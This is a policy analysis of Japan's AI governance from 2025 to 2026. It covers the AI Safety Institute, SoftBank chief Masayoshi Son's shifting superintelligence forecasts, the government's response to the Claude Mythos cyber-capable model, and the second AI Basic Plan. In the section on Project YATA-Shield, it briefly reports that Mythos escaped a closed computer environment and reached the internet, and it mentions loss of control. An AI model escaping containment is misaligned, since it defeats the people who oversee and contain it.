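The institute's origins at Bletchley Park, the order to match Britain and the planned weapons tests could all suggest that officials expect very capable AI. The strongest evidence is a label on the April roadmap, "AGI、汎用AIの実装" (the deployment of "AGI, general-purpose AI"). It is one of two technical developments that officials marked on a timeline running to fiscal 2028, and the other is AI agents in products. Neither AI Basic Plan gives a date for AGI.

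That label is weak evidence of what officials expect. The paper doesn't define it or use it again, and the second half of the label could describe the general-purpose chatbots people already use. The rest of the roadmap looks ordinary. Over the same three years, the institute is to write industry guidelines, propose international standards and help design a certification scheme. If officials expected AGI by 2028, they would presumably plan for more than 100 staff and want to test whether people could keep control of it.

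There is much more evidence that officials want the institute to get people using AI. The April paper defines the institute's purpose as helping to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The economy ministry's January 2026 project plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), gives higher private investment in AI as the intended result of better safety guides and benchmarks. When a Cabinet Office official told the institute's business working group what the government expected of the institute, the official began with charts of Japan's low AI use and investment (Saito, *AISIへの期待*, 2026). J-AISI's *AISIで一緒に未来をつくりませんか* (2025), written for prospective recruits, likewise presents safety as a means to innovation across society.

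Some of this language is typical of budget requests, since the economy ministry was applying to a programme for bringing research into practical use and had good reason to emphasise investment. Murakami, who in 2025 had asked the Expert Panel to keep AGI in view, told it in October 2026 that adopting AI was only a means and that the aim should be growth, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The meeting was about how AI should change the economy, so the remark doesn't show that Murakami had stopped thinking about AGI.

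The institute also has a diplomatic role. It represents Japan among the bodies that decide how to measure AI, and it trains officials from South-East Asia. When Takaichi gave instructions in December to strengthen the institute, she also ordered that Japan host an international AI summit as soon as possible.

Most of what the institute did up to early 2026 served adoption and diplomacy. The exceptions were the weapons tests and the frontier evaluations, which officials added because they had begun to worry about what people could do with the newest models. They expected dangerous AI in the near term, which is a narrower expectation than AGI. The 13 posts that officials asked ministries to fill roughly reflect this balance, with five for industry guidelines, data quality and certification, and three for AI security and national defence.

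## Industry claims of imminent superintelligence and the official response

Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of SoftBank Group, is Japan's best-known forecaster of superintelligence. SoftBank is an investment company whose main holdings include the chip designer Arm and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Since October 2023, Son has been predicting when machines will become far more intelligent than people. He met the Prime Minister later on the same day that he gave his shortest forecast for AGI. The two AI Basic Plans contain almost nothing about superintelligence.

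### Son's forecasts from 2023 to 2026

Son had talked for years about a "singularity", his usual word for AI overtaking people, but he first put a date on it on 4 October 2023, at SoftBank's annual conference for business customers. According to a Reuters report on CNN (2023), he expected AGI, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in almost all areas, within ten years, and said it would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined. He expected artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000, within 20 years. Son thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade. Rene Haas, who runs Arm, said only that he expected it in his lifetime. Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) gave an earlier date from the same speech, with AI reaching ten times humanity's intelligence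 by 2030.

On 21 June 2024 Son brought both dates forward. Robson (2024), in *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*, reported that he now expected AGI in three to five years and ASI in about ten. He had also lowered his definition of AGI, to about ten times smarter than humans. In a letter to shareholders with the same date, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) was more cautious about AGI. He expected it in "less than ten years" and thought it would be no greater than a human genius. He wrote that it would not dramatically change daily life or society's rules as long as it worked within human norms. The upheaval would come with ASI, once many AGI models began to stimulate one another and improve rapidly. On this account, only ASI counts as transformative AI.

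That October he shortened his forecast for AGI again, to two or three years, according to The Japan Times (2024). He also said AI would soon watch a family's health, call the doctor, buy groceries, make reservations, choose investments and tutor the children. Later that month he told a conference in Riyadh that ASI would exist by 2035. The Star's *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024), a Reuters story, reports that he predicted $900 trillion of investment, while Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in ‘Super-AI’ isn’t that much, says SoftBank CEO* gives the figure as $9 trillion. The larger figure must be an error, since it is about eight times what the world produces in a year.

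He made his shortest forecast on 3 February 2025. He told an audience in Tokyo that AGI would arrive in much less than two years and that large Japanese corporations would be the first to use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025). His next two yearly letters to shareholders give no date for AGI. In the 2026 letter, the abbreviation appears only in a footnote, in the name of a new Arm chip, the AGI CPU.

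In June 2025 Son told shareholders he wanted SoftBank to become the biggest "platform provider" for ASI within ten years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025). He meant a company, like Google or Apple today, that the rest of an industry depends on. A year later, aged 68, he said he would stay for another 10 to 15 years to bring ASI about. AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026) reports that he still defined ASI as 10,000 times smarter than a human.

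The table converts his forecasts into calendar years.

| Date of forecast | AGI expected | ASI expected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | by 2033 | by 2043 |
| June 2024 (speech) | 2027 to 2029 | about 2034 |
| October 2024 | 2026 or 2027 | by 2035 |
| February 2025 | well before February 2027 | no date |
| June 2026 | no date | in his seventies, about 2027 to 2037 |

Between October 2023 and February 2025, the latest predicted date for AGI moved more than six years earlier. The predicted date for ASI moved nine years earlier in the first eight months of that period and has since moved slightly later.

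Son's 2026 letter, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026), also has a milder tone than the speeches. He dropped the factor of 10,000 and asked readers to think of ASI as superintelligence "guided by wisdom". He called it a tool, a colleague and a partner, and wrote that he did not believe it would replace humans. One of his examples is a research assistant, a role that is hard to reconcile with an ASI 10,000 times as intelligent as the researcher.

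### What can be tested

No test could confirm the factor of 10,000, because no scale of intelligence supports that kind of ratio. An IQ score shows where someone ranks among other people, so a person who scores 200 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 100. Son has also compared ASI with different things at different times: "human intelligence", "human wisdom" and a single human brain. He did not choose a measure that others could check, such as the longest job an AI system can finish without help.

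At the October 2023 conference, Junichi Miyakawa, who runs SoftBank Group's telecoms company, SoftBank Corp., gave a talk that SoftBank (2023) wrote up under the heading "two more years until the Singularity". Two years later, AI had not reached the point of surpassing people in almost all areas, most obviously in physical work. In June 2026, Son still described intelligence beyond that of humans as something AI was "evolving into".

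Son's February 2025 forecast has about two months left, and the deadline implied by "much sooner than two years" has arguably passed. Whether he was right depends on which of his definitions of AGI applies. If AGI means the work of a human genius, the best models of late 2026 have a fair claim to it in mathematics and programming, though not in most physical tasks, but they have no credible claim to ten times the intelligence of all humanity. The household tasks he described in October 2024 are a better test because a family could try them. AI agents can now do several of those tasks.

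Reuters described his earlier record as mixed. His predictions about the mobile internet largely came true, but those about the "internet of things", the networking of everyday objects, did not.

His economic figures are much less radical than his language. In his June 2025 SoftBank Group letter, *It all began with a photo*, he predicted that in ten years a few leading ASI companies would generate value equal to at least 5 per cent of the world's GDP, or about 1,300 trillion yen. That implies a world economy of about 26,000 trillion yen, or $180 trillion at the exchange rate he used elsewhere in the letter. The world economy was about $110 trillion in 2024. He was therefore assuming that superintelligence would make a few companies extremely rich while the world economy grew by between 4 and 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, slightly below the average since 2000.

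Son made a bolder estimate in July 2026, when he said AI-related industries would take over about 20 per cent of world GDP by 2040 and would need almost $5 trillion of investment a year, according to WSB-TV's *SoftBank Group's CEO says $5 trillion a year needed globally* (2026). These industries could reach that share even if the world economy grew at an ordinary rate, so the figures do not show whether Son expects output itself to grow much faster.

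### SoftBank's stake in the forecasts

When Son first predicted a date for AGI, SoftBank had not invested in OpenAI. It did hold shares in Arm, which it had bought in 2016 for 3.3 trillion yen and listed on the stock market a few weeks before his speech. In the speech he called Arm core to the "AI revolution". SoftBank's holdings, net of debt, doubled in value from 14 trillion to 28 trillion yen in the year to March 2024, mostly because Arm's shares rose.

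SoftBank invested an initial $2.2 billion in OpenAI in its 2024 financial year. By the time of the February 2025 forecast, it was considering another $15 billion to $25 billion and was committing $15 billion to Stargate, a project to build computing capacity in the United States, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Herald (2025). By June 2025 it had promised OpenAI up to $32.2 billion in all. Constantin (2026) reported in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* that the total paid reached $64.6 billion in October 2026, for about 13 per cent of the company. The last $10 billion came from the largest sale of high-yield corporate bonds on record.

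SoftBank made a net profit of about 5 trillion yen in the year to March 2026, the largest any Japanese company had reported, partly because of higher valuations for OpenAI and other holdings, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group’s FY 2025 Net Profit Hits Japan Record* (2026). Those valuations depend partly on investors expecting much more powerful AI, so Son benefits financially when investors believe his predictions.

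He may still be sincere, since someone who borrows billions to buy shares in a company probably believes it will succeed. His predicted dates also don't simply track the size of SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. They moved closer fastest while SoftBank was still deciding how much to invest, and became vaguer in 2026, when its stake was largest. His interest in the outcome is a reason to give his forecasts little weight, but a ministry can't infer from it whether AGI is near.

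On 4 October 2026, Son said in Kyoto, beside President Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, that superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous" and that countries had to build trust to control the threat. Constantin notes that Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic. Son was talking about misuse by people. In his 2025 letter, he had considered a different danger, a very capable AI without empathy, and dismissed it because he did not believe AI was "that foolish".

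### Two prime ministers and the developers

The February 2025 forecast was part of a sales event at which SoftBank and OpenAI presented a joint venture, SB OpenAI Japan, and a product called Cristal intelligence to Japanese business leaders (SoftBank, 2025). The product would use AI agents tailored to each company. Son called it the world's first advanced AI service for large corporations and planned to extend it to government, medicine and education. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Tokyo audience that the world would need a great deal of computing power and that most of the value would be made "at the very front of that frontier", according to Energy Connects' *SoftBank, OpenAI Team Up to Develop AI for Japan Business*.

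Later that day the two men visited Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba. The official record, *Meeting with Mr. SON Masayoshi and Mr. Sam Altman* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025), is a single sentence confirming the meeting. According to a Kyodo report published by JST (2025), Son told Ishiba about the venture, and Ishiba promised to strengthen collaboration between Japan and the United States on AI. The public record does not show whether Son repeated his forecast at the meeting, but he had made it in front of the press a few hours earlier, so the Prime Minister's staff almost certainly knew about it.

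Ishiba had good reasons unrelated to AGI to see Son that week. He was about to meet President Trump for the first time, and Son had appeared in public with Trump twice since the election. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a chatbot that drew worldwide attention. A large Japanese investment in American AI was useful to Ishiba however capable AI turned out to be.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 29 October 2025. *Courtesy Call from Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2025), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, records only that the meeting took place on that date. Amodei had written a year earlier that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields might arrive as early as 2026. Takaichi's published comments were about Anthropic's work with Japan AISI and her hope that the company would invest in Japan. In both this meeting and the previous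 one, a prime minister met someone who expected extremely capable AI within a few years, and responded publicly by talking about cooperation and investment.

### Experts and politicians

The AI Basic Plans are poor evidence of what Yutaka Matsuo himself expects of AI. He has chaired the government's main advisory bodies on AI since 2023 and has had more opportunities than any other Japanese expert to present a forecast to ministers. But a chair has to produce a text that the whole group accepts, so the Cabinet receives the panel's collective advice.

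Two other panel members were more explicit at the November 2025 meeting. Akiko Murakami raised AGI, and Hiroaki Kitano predicted that AI would replace labour. Neither has a financial stake in OpenAI comparable to Son's, so officials could not dismiss the whole idea as a SoftBank sales pitch.

Among politicians, the clearest forecast of transformative change comes from Takahiro Anno, a former AI engineer who leads the Mirai party. In an interview broadcast on 26 July 2026, he said AI could bring changes equal to or greater than those of the industrial revolution, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*. His reason was that generative AI lets people buy "thinking intelligence" cheaply, which he expected to change the nature of the state and affect policy in many fields.

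Anno's argument required only reasoning that was cheap and good enough, not AGI. A town office that could afford one planning specialist might soon have the equivalent of fifty, and could check every building application on the day it arrived. He gave no date and said the revolution was just beginning. In the same interview he argued against cutting the consumption tax, which suggests that expecting enormous change does little to displace ordinary politics.

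### What reached the government through investment

SoftBank has had more success with projects than with forecasts. In July 2026 the government announced that it would fund Noetra, a company set up by SoftBank Corp., Sony, NEC and Honda to build a Japanese foundation model with a national research institute. Asia Times reports that Noetra's president, Hironobu Tanba, is a senior executive at SoftBank Corp. The Nation's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* reported in the spring that the four founders each hold more than 10 per cent, and that the state programme to which the company planned to apply offers 1 trillion yen over five years.

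None of the published reasons for Noetra involves superintelligence. The founders' announcement, Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, presents the model as a basis for robots and other physical AI, and counts 44 investors. Tanba argues that companies that depend on foreign models risk leaking confidential information abroad. The Japanese government worries that the country's industry and national security will suffer as the United States and China move ahead. These reasons would hold even if AI improved only slowly from here.

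Son's forecast would make the case for Noetra either much stronger or much weaker. If ASI arrives by 2035 and a few companies control it, a country without its own developer would be very exposed. But a consortium with a share of 1 trillion yen over five years would have almost no chance of catching up with OpenAI, to which SoftBank alone has paid about ten times that amount. SoftBank can do well in either case because it has money in both Noetra and OpenAI, a hedge the state does not have.

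Son also has reason to deal with the government over electricity. In June 2026 he told shareholders that SoftBank wanted to invest in Tokyo Electric Power, the utility the state took over after the Fukushima nuclear accident. If the utility joined his group, he said, SoftBank would increase the power supply and bring AI data centres to Japan. To approve such an investment, officials would need a view on how much electricity data centres will use, but not on superintelligence.

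### What officials have said

When the AI Strategic Headquarters approved the draft of the second plan on 10 July 2026, Takaichi spoke of "high-performance AI". Her remarks, as published by the Prime Minister's Office, do not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. She said high-performance AI could help solve Japan's problems and strengthen the nation, but that it brought new risks, such as misuse in cyberattacks. She promised concentrated public and private investment in three areas: industries such as AI robotics, work that would ease labour shortages, and strategic fields such as defence and cybersecurity.

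She also wanted the government itself to be able to evaluate high-performance AI, and promised to actively review the AI Promotion Act and other rules for that purpose. She would have had little reason to ask for this if she thought AI had nearly stopped improving. However, the danger she named was one that existing models already posed.

The term AGI appears in official papers from before the summer of 2026, usually in discussion notes or the corner of a chart. In April 2026 it appeared on the Japan AISI timeline and in the notes on the panel's working groups, where speakers disagreed about how soon to expect AGI. The LDP's 2024 white paper had gone further and mentioned loss of control. So officials and politicians were familiar with the idea when they left it out of the text that binds ministers.

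### Why the plans leave it out

Officials may have doubted the forecasts. Son gave them reason to, since he changed his predicted date for AGI three times between October 2023 and February 2025. The working-group speaker who expected no AGI soon shared this doubt, and the government's estimate of the labour that AI and robots will save is consistent with it. But other people in the same discussions expected faster progress. Doubt about timing is also a weak reason to leave something out of a national plan. The government publishes the odds of a great earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, and prepares for one even though nobody knows when it will strike. Officials could have treated AGI the same way if they thought it unlikely but possible.

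Takaichi's remarks on 12 November 2026 are more direct evidence that officials were thinking mainly about labour and industry. After meeting companies that make robots and other physical AI, she said the technology did not take people's jobs and would relieve labour shortages, especially in the regions. She said it would also free workers from heavy and dangerous tasks and let them do more creative ones. The Prime Minister's Office record of her remarks includes a target of about 10 million AI robots in use by 2040, or roughly one for every seven people now in work in Japan. That target raises practical questions about who will build the robots, who will pay for them and whether a care home can use them safely.

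This explains what officials put into the plans better than what they left out. AGI would affect the labour market more than anything in the plans, so a government worried about labour has good reason to consider it. Takaichi's assurance that robots will leave people the creative work assumes that AI will stay worse than people at it. Discussing AGI in the plans would have forced officials to defend that assumption to a public already uneasy about AI. They may have preferred not to raise it, although no document shows that they discussed the choice. In his 2026 letter, Son promises that ASI will not replace humans, which suggests that even an enthusiast finds the subject awkward.

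A preference for frequent revision fits the record well. Officials had always meant to rewrite the plan every year, so they had little to gain from committing to a contested forecast, and a wrong one would have embarrassed them. Yet the same government published investment projections up to fiscal 2040 and a target for robots in that year, so officials are willing to look fifteen years ahead when an industry wants support. They could have included two or three scenarios for AI itself without choosing between them. Yearly revision would have made that easier, because they could have dropped the scenarios that failed.

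The least supported explanation is that officials were wary of companies with money at stake. Such caution would be sensible, given what SoftBank stands to gain, but there is little sign that officials acted on it. They built the investment projections largely from companies' own plans. The government agreed to fund a company with a SoftBank executive as its president, and Takaichi asked Anthropic to invest more. If officials did distrust the industry's forecasts, their caution was very selective, because they still relied on its investment figures.

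Frequent revision and a focus on labour and industry probably explain most of the omission, and doubt about the dates probably made it easier. The best evidence is that three years of predictions from Son had little visible effect on the plans, while the arrival of models that could find and exploit software flaws did change officials' approach. Within months, officials were writing about "highly capable frontier AI" and asking how the state could test it. In November 2026, with a working group proposing binding duties for the developers of such models, Takaichi spoke publicly about loss of control.

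## The second AI Basic Plan, July 2026

The Cabinet adopted the second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, 203 days after the first. Officials kept the first plan's hopes about population decline, investment and wages, and its four policies of using AI, building it, making it trustworthy and working alongside it. They rewrote most of the passages on AI's abilities and dangers. The new text describes more capable AI and puts the most capable models in a separate category, but it contains no forecast of AGI.

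### Why the rewrite came so soon

Officials said they revised the plan early because agentic AI was spreading. The Cabinet Office's English translation states that the situation "has once again changed significantly" in six months. A June Jiji Press report, carried by Japan Herald, also attributed the early revision to rapid advances in the technology.

Advances in AI explain the revision's content better than its timing. Before the Cabinet adopted the first plan, Prime Minister Takaichi had already ordered an expanded version due by the summer of 2026, so a second plan would have appeared then even if AI had barely improved.

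The ruling Liberal Democratic Party seems to have supplied some of the plan's new ideas. In April, its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) declared that the era of agentic AI had begun. It described systems that make their own plans to reach a goal, act, check the results and choose the next step. The Cabinet's definition of agentic AI has almost the same steps. The paper's May edition also has a section on moving from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty", and the plan now uses the second phrase.

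### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, in a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could test the model and work out defences.

The software that runs banks, hospitals and power stations contains many unnoticed flaws. Finding a serious one used to take a specialist a long time, which limited how many attacks criminals or hostile states could mount. A model that finds them quickly helps both defenders and attackers, but defenders then have to repair each flaw on systems in use, which can take weeks.

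*今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる* (Sakamoto, 2026), written for the Daiwa Institute of Research, describes how Japanese government and business responded to the alarm over Claude Mythos. Within about a week, British and American evaluators had reported that Mythos was better at cybersecurity tasks than earlier models. The LDP issued an emergency proposal. On 24 April, the finance minister met representatives of the financial regulator, the central bank, the stock exchange group and the largest banks. By 12 May, Takaichi had told officials to draw up urgent measures for critical infrastructure, according to Bernama's *Japan To Urgently Develop Cybersecurity Measures Due To Threats From Advanced AI* (2026).

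Masaaki Taira, who leads the LDP's work on cybersecurity, said Japan "must involve Big Tech" in its response, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”* (2026). Japan had little choice, because an American company decided who could use the model. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the government and some Japanese financial institutions had obtained access by early June, about two months after the announcement.

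Some people thought the alarm excessive, and Sakamoto lists their reasons. Anthropic had published details of only some of the flaws, so outsiders could not tell how many needed urgent repair. Attackers had already misused earlier versions of Claude. Some of Mythos's success may have come from the software around it, which lets it work through a long task by itself. Sakamoto adds that about a month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber performed about as well as Mythos in British tests.

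The first objection is a fair reason to doubt the headline numbers. The others make the problem look larger, because they imply the danger doesn't depend on one company keeping one model private. Sakamoto reaches much the same conclusion and advises companies to prepare for every new model.

### What Project YATA-Shield does

On 18 May, six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, ministries adopted a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield. The name stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror in Japanese tradition. According to slides from the health ministry (厚生労働省), *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, the idea is to see the threat accurately and then defend against it.

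Under the package, the government supports organisations that depend on software by warning infrastructure operators, training specialists and strengthening its own systems. It starts with finance and then extends the work to other sectors. To find and fix software flaws, officials work with foreign governments and large technology companies, Japan AISI gives technical support, and the state develops its own defensive tools. The government also asks software companies to produce fixes faster, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

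On the same day, nine government offices sent infrastructure operators an alert that named Mythos. It mostly asks for ordinary precautions. A regional water company, for example, would list all the software it uses, install security updates promptly, keep backups and control who can log in. It would also decide in advance who may take a system out of service for an urgent repair, and practise keeping the water flowing while cut off from outside networks. The alert tells senior managers to treat these precautions as an investment and asks them to report incidents. Officials said they would check progress through the responsible ministries.

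These are sensible requests that would help against human attackers too, but their weakness is that they take time to carry out. The alert warns that attackers may exploit flaws extremely soon after they are discovered, and that many flaws may need attention at once. A water company with two computer specialists can't repair forty systems in a day. Sakamoto found no decisive defence and recommended the same basic precautions, with more money and more preparation for recovery.

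The alert deals only with attackers who misuse AI. But as Sakamoto notes, Anthropic had also reported that Mythos had found its own way out of a closed computer environment and reached the internet. The alert doesn't address whether people can contain such a model.

The government has since built the package into its regular policy. In the second AI Basic Plan, it promises to use very capable models to look for flaws in the state's important systems. On 31 July, the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, which the Prime Minister chairs, adopted common standards for critical infrastructure and a document called "Cybersecurity 2026" that covers YATA-Shield, according to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune.

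### The two plans side by side

The table compares the passages that changed most, using the Cabinet Office's English translations of the first plan and the second.

| Subject | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A fast-improving technology that now includes agents and robots | "An entity" that can make and carry out decisions for organisations and society |
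| National strength | AI "influences" it | How Japan puts agentic AI to use is "directly linked" to it |
| AX | A definition within one item on company management | The plan's main theme, for every organisation |
| Technical risks | Misjudgement, hallucination, inappropriate output | Large-scale failures from chains of malfunctions |
| Security risks | Cyberattacks | Autonomous cyberattacks, and terrorism that includes chemical, biological and nuclear attacks |
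| Dependence on other countries | Japan's "autonomy and indispensability" | Open "AI sovereignty" |
| The AI Promotion Act | Apply it | Apply it and keep reviewing it |
| People's role | "Human capabilities" | The same abilities, with responsibility for decisions at the centre |

The reference to terrorism is easy to miss because it appears without explanation in an item for the police, between a mention of fraud and a promise of better skills. But the first plan had named no danger on this scale.

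### AI that makes decisions, and AI that makes AI

The second plan gives a new description of AI, which it says is changing from a tool that helps people draft documents into something that can make decisions and act on them. It says better reasoning has strengthened AI's "thinking ability", and progress with images and sound has given it "eyes and ears". The plan then defines agentic AI and notes that organisations in many countries are beginning to run entire operations with it, including in national security.

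The second plan concludes that how a country uses AI agents affects its economic, military and technological power, because a company or an army that decides faster has an advantage. The first plan made a weaker version of this point when it noted that other countries saw AI as a matter of national strength.

The passage also states that "AI creating AI" has become possible. The Cabinet Office's Japanese text explains this in brackets as ＡＩコーディングの実用化, meaning that AI has become good enough at programming for practical use. Without that explanation, the phrase could refer to something more ambitious, the best-known argument for expecting superintelligence, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still.

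Programming is a large part of AI research, so if AI does more of the programming, developers can try more ideas and progress may speed up. The plan doesn't make this connection. It mentions AI creating AI once, as an achievement, and includes no related risk, forecast or policy, although the Hiroshima code lists models that train other models as a risk.

### Chains of malfunctions

The plan's new technical risk is that a small failure can lead to a large one. In the earlier example, a hospital's purchasing agent orders ten times too many gloves. The supplier's agent could then divert deliveries from other hospitals to fill the order, and those hospitals' agents would detect a shortage and order extra. Prices would rise across the region before anyone had come to work, even though each agent had done roughly what its owner wanted.

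No agent in this example is very intelligent. The harm comes from the number of agents, the speed at which they act and the fact that no one is watching the whole system. It resembles loss of control in that people may be unable to stop the process in time, but they could still switch the agents off once they noticed. The new risk is a good reason to finish the study of trading between agents, which the second plan keeps but still gives no deadline.

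Autonomous cyberattacks require more capable AI. Officials describe agents that find a weakness, plan an attack, carry it out and change the plan when something fails. The corresponding policy item refers to attacks that "maliciously use AI", so officials evidently have in mind a human attacker who starts the agent. An agent that attacked a system on its own initiative would fall outside that item.

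To deal with these risks, the plan combines laws and guidelines that change with the technology, controls that developers build into their models, and requirements that organisations make clear who is responsible for what. The built-in controls are the most relevant to AI that people might not be able to direct, but the plan leaves their design to technical standards that do not yet exist.

### Open AI sovereignty

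Officials use "AI sovereignty" to mean the ability to choose and keep running trustworthy AI without depending too much on one country or company. They call it "open" because Japan would still work with friendly countries and divide tasks among them. Japan would also make itself hard to replace, mainly in chips, materials, equipment and data from its workplaces.

The plan gives the example of GENAI, the government's own AI service, through which about 180,000 government employees are using AI. Officials want it to work with several models so that ministries can switch to another supplier if a foreign company raises its prices or withdraws its model.

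The Cabinet Office's draft of 19 June listed computing power, data platforms and applications among the areas where Japan needs more autonomy. By July, officials had added models to the list and inserted a promise to secure the whole supply chain "from minerals to software".

Having many suppliers does not guarantee access to the best model. Even if GENAI had offered ten models in April 2026, none would have matched Mythos at finding flaws, because Anthropic had not yet given the government access. If the best models stay only slightly better than the rest, being able to switch is most of what a government needs. If the gap grows, or if developers keep their best models private more often, a country with many suppliers but no access to the best models may still be in a weak position. Under the plan, Japan would respond by developing its own models and making other countries depend on Japanese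 hardware. That dependence would give Japan something to bargain with even if its own models stay behind.

### AX, and who answers for a decision

AX, or AI transformation, means reorganising work around AI. A tax office that gives its staff a chatbot to write letters has adopted AI, but under AX it would ask whether it needs the letters, which decisions an agent could make and what the staff should do instead. The first plan defined the term only in an item about company management. The second plan applies it to ministries, hospitals, schools and small firms as well.

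To carry out the plan, the government is reorganising an existing council on digital reform and creating a team in the Cabinet Secretariat to work across ministries. On the day the Headquarters approved the plan, it discussed an interim strategy for vertical AI in 19 fields, including drug development and police work, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026). Officials added a fourth principle to the plan's three, that people should try things and learn from them without assuming that government must never be wrong.

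The plan also aims to keep people responsible for decisions, which is in tension with fast automated decision-making. A footnote lists three ways to keep people involved. Under "human in the loop", people take part in the task. Under "human on the loop", they design and monitor the process while AI does the work. Under "human in the lead", they treat AI as a tool and keep the initiative.

A city office that receives 400 applications for nursery places could use any of these approaches. A clerk could approve each result, which would take days. A supervisor could check twenty results and watch for odd patterns, which is quicker but will miss some mistakes. Or staff could decide which families should have priority and use the agent only to sort the forms. The plan describes these as ideas under discussion and doesn't choose among them.

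The difficulty grows as AI improves. A clerk who finds that the agent is right 999 times out of 1,000 will soon approve everything without reading it. The clerk would still be legally responsible but would no longer exercise much judgement. Officials worry about people becoming too dependent on AI, and they want schools to keep offline learning so that pupils don't lose abilities. They also plan to reconsider the 2019 principles of human-centred AI. Like the first plan, the second assumes, without arguing for it, that human judgement will remain worth adding.

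### Reviewing the Act and hosting a summit

In the first plan, the government treated the AI Promotion Act as settled and promised to use it. In the second, it promises to review the Act "proactively and continuously" because of the risks from very capable models. Under the plan, the AI Strategic Headquarters will receive information about new capabilities, incidents and test results, and ministries will use it to check their own rules. By November, a working group had proposed binding duties for some developers.

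This is a large change for a government that had defended a law without penalties a year earlier. It also makes up for the Act's open-ended review clause, but it is only a policy, and a later Cabinet could drop it.

In the second plan, the government also promises to hold an international AI summit in Japan "at an early date", without specifying when. Takaichi first asked for one in December 2025. On 10 July 2026 she told the AI strategy minister, Kimi Onoda, to arrange it quickly with other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

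The summit's stated purpose is to build trustworthy AI together with other countries and to lead international cooperation. This is broader and more commercial than the aim of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where governments discussed catastrophic harm. Elsewhere in the plan, officials say that Japan will lead discussions on governing the most capable models. The summit would be an obvious place for those discussions, and Japan's experience with the Hiroshima process would help. Japan would have more influence over the discussions if it could test those models itself.

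### No AGI in English or Japanese

The English translation of the second plan contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". The Japanese text that the Headquarters approved four days before the Cabinet decision doesn't contain them either, in Japanese or as abbreviations. The word 汎用 ("general-purpose") appears only in a footnote about AI specialists, where it describes generic products that don't suit a particular workplace. Neither version mentions loss of control or uses the name Mythos.

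The most striking phrase in the English text, "highly capable frontier AI", is also stronger than the Japanese, 高性能ＡＩ, which simply means "high-performance AI". The government's translators used that wording in June and changed it for the final version. They seem to have replaced it everywhere, because the promised research on high-performance chips became research on "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors" in the July translation.

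The plan doesn't define high-performance AI, but the May alert to infrastructure operators defines it as AI with higher cybersecurity performance. If officials carried that meaning into the plan, its category for the most capable models began as a category for models that are good at attacking and defending software.

In practice, the narrow definition may still cover the most capable general models. Mythos came from Anthropic's work to improve Claude as a whole, so its skill with software flaws was partly a result of general progress. But a definition based on cybersecurity alone would miss a model that was dangerous in biology, or skilled at deceiving its developers, without being exceptional at cybersecurity.

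The overview of the LDP's April paper cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who helped popularise the term AGI. The Cabinet adopted much of the paper's vocabulary for agents and sovereignty, but did not adopt "AGI".

### A rise of 0.2 percentage points

Officials expect AI to bring "further accelerated growth" across Japan. According to a footnote to that phrase, the growth rate of total factor productivity should rise by 0.2 percentage points as companies adopt AI faster. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

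The same footnote gives investment figures up to fiscal 2040, about 14 years after the plan. If the extra 0.2 points lasted that long, productivity would end up about 2.8% higher than it otherwise would have been (1.002^14 ≈ 1.028).

That would help a country with a shrinking workforce, but it is far less than transformative AI would be expected to add. At that rate, AI alone would take almost 350 years to double productivity. Doubling it in 14 years would take about 5 extra percentage points of growth a year, roughly 25 times the official figure.

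The number depends on assumptions that the plan mostly leaves out. The footnote attributes the estimate to a joint meeting of two economic councils on 24 June, and its only stated condition is that adoption speeds up. It doesn't state the starting rate, how long the extra growth would last or how capable AI would become. A forecast based on adoption can easily leave out improvement in the technology, even though a company that starts using AI in 2035 would get a much better system than one that started in 2026.

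Total factor productivity also leaves out part of AI's effect. If a warehouse buys fifty robots and produces more, economists attribute much of the gain to the extra capital. The yearly gain of 1.3 per cent in the Cabinet Office's July slides is in output per worker or per hour, which is a broader measure, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

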